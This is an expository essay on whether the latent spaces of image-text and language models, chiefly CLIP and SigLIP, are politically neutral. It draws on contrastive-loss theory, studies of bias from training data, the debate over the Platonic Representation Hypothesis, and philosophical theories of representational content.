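Watanabe's theorem rules out one kind of neutrality, since it shows that no latent space can treat all properties alike and still be useful for comparing things. It also supports Boisnard against the idea that a latent space is equally open in every direction. Every useful space has to favour some properties, but that alone doesn't make it political, because favouring one property over another isn't always political.

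A network that gives edges more weight than colours places a red chair closer to a blue chair than to a red apple, while one that gives colours more weight would place it closer to the apple. Both weightings are unequal, but neither is political. The horse program shows that a weighting can even be plainly mistaken without being political.

The same emphasis on edges can matter when the inputs are political. If two parties print posters with the same layout, one in red and one in blue, the network places the posters close together because it gives little weight to color, which voters use to tell them apart. Whether that makes the weighting political depends on facts the theorem doesn't cover, such as what people use the network for and whether the error harms one party more than the other.

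Unequal weighting is also too common to show that a latent space is political. Even an untrained network, whose weights are still random, will usually place some pictures closer together than others. If unequal weighting were enough, the word "political" would apply to nearly every network and could not distinguish between them. CLIP and SigLIP both weight properties unequally, yet they rank African masks very differently. Explaining the difference requires finding out which properties each network gives more weight, and calling either ranking political requires showing what is political about that weighting.

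## How data, architecture and objectives decide what stands out

The weight a network gives each property depends on its training data, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the operations they perform) and its training objective. These tend to vary together. Of the three models Boisnard compared, the two versions of CLIP share an architecture but learned from different data, while SigLIP differs from both in data and objective. His comparison therefore cannot show which difference accounts for the masks' scores. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. For image-text models, they can also work out mathematically which similarities the objective rewards.

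### The objectives of CLIP and SigLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying texts. Training handles the pairs in batches, in CLIP's case 32,768 at a time. Within a batch, the network computes the cosine of every image with every caption and multiplies it by a scale factor k, which training also adjusts. The result is a matching score, s = k × cos. (It concerns one image and one text, whereas a score on a semantic axis compares two texts.) For each image, a formula known as softmax turns the matching scores of the N captions into probabilities:

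P(caption 1 belongs to the image) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N))

The error, or loss, is −ln of the probability CLIP assigns to the correct caption. CLIP also chooses among the images in the batch for each caption, and averages the two losses.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced this multiple-choice test with a yes-or-no test of whether the image and caption in each pair belong together. SigLIP's matching score is s = k × cos + b, where b is another number that training adjusts. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into the probability that the pair is real. The loss is −ln σ(s) for a real pair and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a mismatched one.

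CLIP's loss depends on the gap between an image's scores with different captions, while SigLIP's depends on how high each score is. Suppose an image scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with a wrong one. Softmax gives the correct caption a probability of 0.88, so CLIP's loss for choosing the caption is only 0.13. SigLIP's loss for the correct pair is 0.05, but the wrong pair adds 1.31, because a score of 1 gives it a 73 per cent probability of being a match.

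### The ideal matching score

Suppose a network could give each pair any score at all. Which scores would make the loss as small as possible?

Take SigLIP first. Write p(t) for how often a text t occurs among all captions, and p(t | i) for how often it occurs as a caption of image i. In a batch, the image appears with one caption of its own and with ν captions that belong to other images. Real pairings of i with t therefore occur in proportion to p(t | i), and mismatched ones in proportion to ν × p(t). The odds that a pairing is real are

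p(t | i) / (ν × p(t))

The loss is smallest when σ(s) equals the true probability, and s is then the logarithm of these odds:

s = ln [p(t | i) / p(t)] − ln ν

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It is positive if the text accompanies this image more often than it accompanies images in general, negative if less often, and zero if equally often.

In CLIP's multiple-choice test, the probability that a given caption is the correct one is proportional to p(t | i) / p(t) by Bayes' rule. Softmax makes it proportional to e^s, where s is the model's score for the pair, so the two agree when s = ln [p(t | i) / p(t)] plus a constant. The constant could vary by image if the model only chose captions for images, or by caption if it only chose images for captions. Because it does both, the constant must be the same for all pairs. *Weighted Point Set Embedding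 for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) derives it for both models.

To see what this means for the masks, treat the word "political" as the text and suppose that it occurs in the following shares of captions:

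| Captions of masks | All captions | Ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10 | ln 10 = 2.3 |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | ln 1 = 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | ln 2 = 0.7 |

In the first row, the ideal score of "political" with a mask is 2.3 higher than it would be if the word had no connection with masks. In the second row there is no increase. The third row shows the effect of adding political news photographs to the collection until the word occurs in a tenth of all captions. The increase for masks falls from 2.3 to 0.7, although the mask captions are unchanged. What stands out about an image therefore also depends on the rest of the collection.

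On a semantic axis the constants cancel, because the score is a difference between two texts. For an ideal network,

k × axis score = ln [p(right pole | i) / p(left pole | i)] − ln [p(right pole) / p(left pole)]

An image scores above zero if it goes with the right pole, relative to the left, more often than images in general do. Even a small score can reflect a noticeable difference. One mask scored −0.003 in CLIP, and Uchiyama and colleagues put the usual scale factor of such models near 100, so the difference in matching scores is about −0.3. Relative to the other pole, the mask therefore goes with "apolitical neutral" e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as often as images in general do. Few captions contain those exact words, so in practice the figure depends on what the network has learned from related captions.

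### What still separates the two losses

The two losses have the same ideal apart from a constant, which affects neither rankings nor axis scores. But real networks fall short of that ideal. Uesaka and colleagues point out that training may not find the best solution, and that cosines between vectors with a limited number of entries cannot reproduce every pattern of association.

Networks trained with the two losses can also miss the true ratios by different amounts. Uchiyama and colleagues trained small networks on artificial images and labels with known frequencies. With CLIP's loss, the networks explained at least 99 per cent of the variation in the true ratios in all ten settings. With SigLIP's loss, they explained between 9 and 99 per cent, depending on the number of labels and the dimension of the images.

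*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) identifies a geometric difference between networks that sort every training pair correctly. Suppose image A has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and at most 0.2 with any other, while image B has 0.6 with its own and up to 0.5 with others. Each image is closest to its own caption, so the part of CLIP's loss that picks a caption for each image can approach zero as the scale factor grows. SigLIP's loss cannot, because it needs a single threshold for all pairs, and no threshold is both below 0.3 and above 0.5. SigLIP's training therefore pushes cosines towards being comparable across images. This matters to anyone who applies one cut-off to a whole collection, for example by counting every picture whose cosine with "protest" exceeds 0.4.

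The arrangement of embeddings that minimizes SigLIP's loss also depends on the scale factor. Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024) proved in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* that this arrangement ranges from an even spread to an extreme in which images and texts sit at opposite points.

Both models have a gap between images and texts. In each of eight SigLIP models, Bangachev and colleagues found a flat boundary with all the image vectors on one side and all the text vectors on the other. A photograph of a cat therefore lies apart from the word "cat", and low cosines such as the mask's 0.139 are normal.

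A fair comparison of the losses requires the same training data for both. Zhai and colleagues used WebLI, Google's collection of images and texts. Models trained with SigLIP's loss recognized objects more accurately when batches held fewer than about 32,000 pairs, and the gap narrowed as batches grew. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the losses give different weight to political properties. Scoring Boisnard's masks with two models that differ only in their loss would help to answer that.

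Another experiment by Zhai and colleagues shows how an objective gives weight to a property. A batch of about 16,000 pairs contains some 268 million mismatches, and they ignored most of these while training a version of SigLIP with a fixed image network. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only the hardest mismatches, those with the highest loss, but training failed when they kept only the easiest. Most of the learning thus comes from telling the right caption apart from close competitors. The word "mask" is enough to identify the caption of a mask if the other captions in the batch describe cars, but if they describe other masks, the network needs further properties, such as region, material or history.

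### Evidence from captions

People who assemble a training set influence how often each subject appears in it. Radford and colleagues gathered CLIP's data by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. Suppose the web has two million pairs for "election" and 20,000 for "African mask". The limit would reduce the ratio from 100:1 to 1:1. The rule has no political aim, but it changes p(t) and therefore which associations stand out.

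Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested whether trained networks follow the frequencies in their captions, looking at gender in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the pictures. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the pictures showing only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer each word lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

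A straight line based on the caption figures predicted between 57 and 71 per cent of the variation across words, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, it predicted about 64 per cent. One would expect such a relationship from mutual information, though with the logarithm of the odds instead of the plain share, and curved lines did fit slightly better. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations, as when a word often appears beside another that is strongly linked with one gender.

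The study compares words within finished models and did not retrain CLIP on altered captions, so it supports a causal claim but does not prove one. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white. The captions are still very uneven. People whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures with crime-related captions as in the whole collection, so an ideal network would raise the score for matching such captions with pictures of these people by about ln 3, or 1.1. The racial labels are rough, and even two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

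*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 CLIP-type models, covering 26 datasets and 55 architectures. It used 26 tests of whether a model places one group, such as young people, closer than another group to pleasant words or pictures. In a regression, which estimates the separate effects of several factors, which dataset a model was trained on predicted the strength of these associations. Architecture, the number of weights and the size of the dataset had no significant effect.

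Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality showed the strongest associations. Their effect sizes were 0.61 higher than those of models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. For the data families behind SigLIP, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, the differences from CC12M were 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. These three results are similar, but the models treat African masks differently, so an average over many pleasantness tests is a poor guide to how a model treats a particular subject.

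This was a survey of existing models, not an experiment. Only 17 of the 131 used convolutional image networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Almost all the others used transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. With so little variety, an effect of architecture would be hard to detect.

### Texture and shape

An older experiment did change the data while keeping the architecture the same. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, their answer matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the figure was 22 per cent.

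Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. After training on these pictures, the same architecture classified images by shape 81 per cent of the time. It had hardly needed shape for the original photographs. Even a variant of the network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

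The title's claim about texture has not held up well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several faults in the test. The supposed textures also contained colours and small shapes, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

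Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time, measured how much accuracy remained, and found that ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape. It kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, and 83 per cent after they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

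The repainting experiment still shows that changing only the training images can change which cues dominate, whatever those cues are called. Training methods also matter, since the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid when trained with a modern method. Burgert and colleagues suggest that longer training and more varied alterations of the training images probably helped. They also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour and networks for satellite images more on texture, as one would expect if the useful cues differ between fields.

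Geirhos and colleagues tested four convolutional architectures trained on the same photographs and found that they classified images by shape between 17 and 43 per cent of the time. This 26-point range is less than half the 59-point change from repainting the training images, although both figures come from the same flawed test. Architecture can also set a hard limit. The variant that saw only small patches could not learn how the parts of an object fit together, even if the data made that information useful. Within those limits, data and training decide which properties a network uses.

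### A formula for the weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, bring these influences together in one model. In their account, each attribute that an input may have corresponds to a direction in latent space, and the input's vector is

vector = (weight 1 × direction 1) + (weight 2 × direction 2) + … + noise

The sum runs over the input's attributes. These are the same for every network, but their weights depend on the data, the objective and the architecture.

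Differential salience then means that directions have unequal weights, as in the gallery example. Suppose a wooden mask and a paper poster have vectors of length 1 and share only the "political" direction, and all directions are at right angles. Their cosine similarity is the square of that direction's weight, so it is 0.36 in a network where the weight is 0.6 and about 0.08 in one where it is 0.28.

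The model assumes that attributes correspond to directions, and does not explain why they should.

### Why concepts become directions

Part of the explanation lies in how a language model turns its last vector into a prediction. Call this vector h. Each token w has an output vector u_w, its score is the dot product u_w · h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The odds between two tokens therefore obey

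ln [P(w) / P(w′)] = (u_w − u_w′) · h

Suppose that moving from casual to formal writing multiplies the odds of "children" over "kids" by eight, whatever the text is about. The log odds then rise by ln 8, or about 2.1. If the difference between the two words' output vectors is (2, 0), the first coordinate of h must rise by about 1.05 in every context. Adding the vector (1.05, 0) to h does this, so a direction can represent formality.

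But the equation doesn't force it to be one. The second coordinate has no effect on this choice of word, so a network could add (1.05, 5) in one context and (1.05, −3) in another. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of the error, tends to avoid such unnecessary movement. They studied a simplified model of text in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next token. Parallel shifts were favoured by the combination of next-token prediction with softmax and training by gradient descent. Some of the theory's predictions also held in the Llama 2 language model.

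The argument works best for a concept that changes the odds of particular words in much the same way in every context. Political affiliation may do this to some extent. There is less reason to expect a single direction for a concept whose effect on words varies with context.

When an image-text model scores how well an image matches each of two texts, the difference between the scores likewise depends on the difference between the two text vectors. This is a good reason to use semantic axes with CLIP and SigLIP.

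### Common and simple properties

Frequent properties tend to take up more of a latent space because they account for more of the training error. For example, an autoencoder might have to compress each picture into one number and then recover two unrelated yes-or-no properties from it. Half of the pictures have the first property and 1 per cent have the second. Guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the common property and 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, for the rare one. Using the number to encode the common property therefore removes about 25 times as much error as using it for the rare one, even if the rare one matters more to the people who use the system.

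Rare inputs also have less reliable vectors. Bangachev and colleagues found that separately trained text models had more similar representations of common English words than of rare ones. This is consistent with noise that shrinks in proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that occurs a hundred times as often would have about a tenth of the noise. The name of a small regional party would probably have a noisier vector than that of a governing party because people write about it less.

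A property's simplicity affects how much it stands out, apart from how often it occurs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several properties of their inputs while controlling how often each occurred. Some properties were easy to compute, and others required combining several parts of the input. Even when a network had learned all of them equally well, the simple ones and the ones it had learned first accounted for more of the variation in its vectors.

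Measurements that rely on closeness can therefore miss complex political properties. Two speeches that take opposite political positions on the same topic might have the vectors (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but a probe or a later layer can still use the sign of the second number to tell them apart.

### Further training on partisan text and human preferences

Developers usually train a model further after its main training, and this can again change how much each property stands out. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Political Biases* (2023), Feng and colleagues further trained existing language models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. For each model, the architecture and starting weights stayed the same, but the answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the political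 leaning of the added texts.

The change also affected hate speech detection, a task that does not require political opinions. Models trained on left-leaning texts were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while those trained on right-leaning texts were better at detecting it against groups such as white people and men. These models are small and old by current standards, and the study tested their outputs, not the arrangement of their vectors.

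Most chatbots also go through training on human preferences. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a reward r that predicts their choices. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1, the predicted share of people who prefer the better one is σ(1), or 73 per cent. Developers then train the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best solution is

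new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers to a question about immigration were equally likely before, and 73 per cent of raters prefer the more cautious one. With β = 0.5, the odds become e² to 1, so the model gives the cautious answer 88 per cent of the time. The raters' majority has grown, although every step followed the same rule for both answers. A larger β would reduce the effect, and a different group of raters might reverse it.

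Preference training therefore also gives weight to the properties of answers that raters notice and reward. Its objective depends only on the answers, so, as with refusals, it does not determine how the model represents the question internally.

Later training can also reduce the influence of an earlier stage. *From Global to Local* (2025) examined systems that connect a trained CLIP model to a language model whose weights stay fixed. After further training, the systems' representations became similar whichever CLIP model they had started from, which weakened the effect of CLIP's original biases on the final task. The measured bias also varied with the test data. A finding about how prominent a property is in CLIP therefore may not hold for a product that contains CLIP.

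## Whether agreement between models shows neutrality

Separately trained networks often resemble one another, and defenders of fidelity treat this as evidence that latent spaces simply record the world. The strongest version of their argument has three premises:

1. Separately trained models come to represent things alike, and do so more as they become more capable.
2. The best explanation is that they all track one world.
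3. What the world fixes is not political.

If all three are true, good models converge on a politically neutral representation, and any politics in current models is an error that further progress should reduce.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) asserts the first premise and proposes the second as a hypothesis. It holds that networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and models gradually recover the reality that casts them. The paper makes no claim about politics, so anyone who argues from convergence to neutrality has to add the third premise.

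### Comparing two latent spaces

Two networks use different coordinates, and their vectors often have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare the vectors directly. Instead, they give both networks the same inputs and compare how the inputs relate to one another in each. For each network, they make a table, called a kernel, of the dot products of every pair of vectors.

Huh and colleagues compare such tables by nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k closest inputs in each network and calculate the share that appears on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of these shares over all inputs. If a mask's two nearest neighbours are a statue and another mask in one network, and the same statue and a poster in the other, the mask's share is 1/2.

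Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table. It shifts each network's vectors so that their average is zero, recomputes the two tables, and takes the cosine similarity between them, treating each as one long vector. Suppose one network places a mask, a statue and a poster at 0, 4 and 9 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 9. Each work has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score for k = 1 is 1, but CKA is 0.88 because the distances differ.

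Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the pictures that the vision models placed close together. The highest score for this match was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

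### Agreement by chance

A neighbour score of 0.16 is about 16 times the expected score of two unrelated networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this expected score is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024, so if the networks were unrelated, each neighbour on the first list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being on the second, which gives an expected score of 0.0098.

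CKA's baseline is less convenient because it depends on the networks, including their width, which is the number of entries in each vector. When vectors are long and inputs are few, even unrelated tables look somewhat alike, and this spurious similarity grows roughly in proportion to width divided by n, the number of inputs.

Depth can also raise the reported similarity, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 144. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they could seem to converge even if they didn't.

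To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the original score:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

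Gröger and colleagues applied this null calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86). After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the calibrated scores did not systematically increase with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other but not on how near they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

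### How much agreement survives

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles in it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

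When Koepke and colleagues expanded the neighbour lists to 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between image and text models stayed stable. They infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't fully explain the gap.

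Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a huge collection than in a small one. The score therefore falls at least partly because the test is stricter. This objection is fair, but the main finding still holds, since models agree less on fine distinctions than on broad ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that only local agreement survives. It objects that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways at once, since the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length,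 and counted the links that two trees share. This agreement was above chance in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

You and colleagues then also required the shared links to have similar lengths. In their formula, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other counts as 0.91 of a link under a loose setting and 0.39 under a stricter one. The stricter setting left only 39 per cent of the local agreement and 35 per cent of the global agreement. On this evidence, the contrast between relations and distances matters more than the contrast between local and global structure.

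However, the global measure mostly repeats the local result, because about 88 per cent of the shared links in the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the best match over all layers. The pair of layers with the highest chance agreement tends to set the threshold, even when another pair has the best raw score. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has 0.45 and 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the large model ranks above the small one only before calibration.

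A similar pattern appeared in three of four language model families. The table shows how closely CKA followed model size, where 1 means that larger models always scored higher and −1 that they always scored lower.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

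When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layers in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four model families. Calibration can therefore remove a global trend by itself, and whether models converge globally is again an open question.

The trends are fragile in other ways. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons included only three model sizes each. Even the more robust of the two findings can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before comparing the vectors, and without that step the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

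The first premise is therefore true in a modest form. Vision and language models agree far more than they would by chance, but mainly on broad groupings and much less on distances.

That weakness matters for political readings because scores on a semantic axis depend on distances. Two networks could give a mask the same ten nearest neighbours, all of them masks, while one places the group closer to "politically engaged" and the other closer to "apolitical". High neighbour agreement would therefore not rule out the kind of disagreement Boisnard found between CLIP and SigLIP.

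The differences between these models are mostly not differences of scale, though a defender could argue that the networks contain the same picture on different scales. Shi and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, where two training objectives lead to the same order of distances but stretch the distances differently. But when they checked 136 pairs of real vision and language models, allowing any stretch that preserves the order accounted for only about 0.1 per cent more of the typical difference than simple rescaling and shifting did.

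Models may also differ because they give different weights to the same attributes, as in the formula of Bangachev and colleagues. They extracted the attributes with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions. These attributes often matched across models better than the original vectors did. If models share only the attributes, their convergence doesn't show how much weight each attribute gets.

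### One world or one web

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge on a representation of reality. Fewer representations suit a network that must perform many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also offer a proof for an idealised world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. For networks that learn which observations occur close together in time, the ideal similarity of two observations is their pointwise mutual information, the same quantity as in CLIP's ideal matching score. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do the two sentences those events produced. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences must therefore learn the same similarities.

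Colours come close to this ideal. Distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues obtained a similar layout from the colours that occur together in photographs. This is hard to explain unless text and photographs both reflect the same facts about coloured things and human vision.

The proof fails when one picture fits many sentences or one sentence fits many pictures, as is common with political ideas. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". A photograph of a crowd with flags might show a protest, a victory parade or a state funeral, and viewers often need the caption to tell which. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect models to converge on the properties that matter most to the dispute over neutrality.

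Agreement between models could instead come from shared training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and from Wikipedia and books. They trained pairs of small networks and varied the proportion of training examples each pair shared. In nearly all their settings, pairs with more overlap had more similar representations.

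Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. They made pictures that combined a digit and a shape in various colours. In one condition, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In another, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour together. Networks with more similar tasks had more similar representations, which supports one of the reasons Huh and colleagues give. Overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect. Because the networks were small, the experiments show that shared data can produce convergence, but not how much of the convergence in large models comes from shared data.

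Architecture also contributes to the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with one that reads in both directions. The three resembled one another more than they resembled the fourth by CKA, but not by the neighbour score. The paper leaves open which explanation is right.

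The two explanations partly overlap, because the web is a record of the world. If photographs and texts agree about colours, the pattern in both probably comes from the world. But models would agree just as well about a slant in the record. Suppose web captions use the word "primitive" far more often for pictures of African masks than for other pictures. Two image-text models trained on different halves of that web would both learn to match the word with masks. Their agreement would be evidence of how captions describe the masks, but not evidence that the masks are primitive.

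A more informative test would compare models trained on data that different societies produced separately, since such data is less likely to share one slant. Even then, Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may converge partly because researchers share goals, such as imitating human performance, and because certain designs suit the available hardware.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings agree across models but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. One of its objections is that the supposed endpoint isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This objection is partly about wording, because Huh and colleagues say models converge on a statistical model of reality, which is a representation. A more serious objection is that convergence doesn't establish what the representation is about.

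### What an internal state is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers and philosophers use "representation" differently. Engineers use it for any internal encoding that is useful for a task. Philosophers usually require more, because a state can be correlated with many things without being about all of them. A state's representational content is what it is about.

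The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed how hard it is to work out what a mental state means from what it correlates with. Suppose that some state in an animal's brain normally occurs when the animal sees a dog, but sometimes occurs when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the second case is a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or horse in poor light", and the animal has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A related difficulty is that correlation alone doesn't tell us whether the state is about the dog, the light it reflects or the image on the retina, since all three help cause the state.

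Agreement between models can't solve this problem. One program recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Two networks trained on the same pictures could both learn to rely on the watermark, and their latent spaces would then match closely. We could not tell from the match whether the shared state is about horses, watermarks or pictures from one photographer. Similarly, a state that two image-text models share might be about African masks, the lighting in museum photographs or the vocabulary of auction catalogues.

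Ruth Millikan answers Fodor by arguing that content depends on function. A state is about dogs if systems of that kind evolved to use it in responding to dogs, even if a horse sometimes triggers it. Theories of this type, called teleosemantic, can explain error as a state's failure to do what it is for.

Evolutionary theories of content have trouble with systems that have no evolutionary past. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person, "Swampman". It behaves just like the original, but a strictly evolutionary theory implies that its thoughts are about nothing. Neural networks didn't evolve either, so such a theory would seem to imply that they lack content too.

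Nicholas Shea's theory more readily allows that a network's states have content. He accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it could acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from success and failure. In his theory, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution. What a state is about also depends on the parts of the system that use it.

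Training gives CLIP a history of success and failure, so on Shea's theory its states may well have content. But CLIP succeeds when it matches a picture with its caption, whether or not the caption is fair or true, so its states are probably at least partly about how people describe pictures. If an engineer builds CLIP into a system that checks goods on a production line, where success depends on the goods themselves, the content of the same states might change.

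Landau and Keren therefore recommend asking what a state does in a particular task and which parts of the network use it. Their criticism applies mainly to the strong claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. They allow the weaker claim that models share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, but that includes the habits of the people who write captions.

The philosopher Phillip Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a model represents its target scientifically only if people have justified ways to draw conclusions about the target from the model. Ordinary networks can predict well, but scientists have no agreed way to interpret their parts as features of the target. He thinks a network can meet the standard if its designers build knowledge of the subject into its architecture. General-purpose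 models such as CLIP were not designed this way, so even an accurate one does not necessarily represent the world in a way people can interpret.

### Accurate records of an unequal society

Even if good models do converge on an accurate record of the world, the argument still depends on the third premise, which is doubtful because the world includes the results of politics. Laws, schooling and past exclusion all influence who becomes a surgeon and who becomes a nurse.

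In the classic example, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from web text. They measured an occupation's gender association by comparing its name's average cosine similarity to female words, such as "she", with its average similarity to male words, such as "he". Across 50 occupations, this association had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in the occupation who were women, though nobody had given the program any employment statistics.

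They also adapted a psychological test in which people sort words faster when they associate the categories with each other. In the embeddings, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were, and this effect was almost as large (1.41 standard deviations, against 1.50 for flowers and insects).

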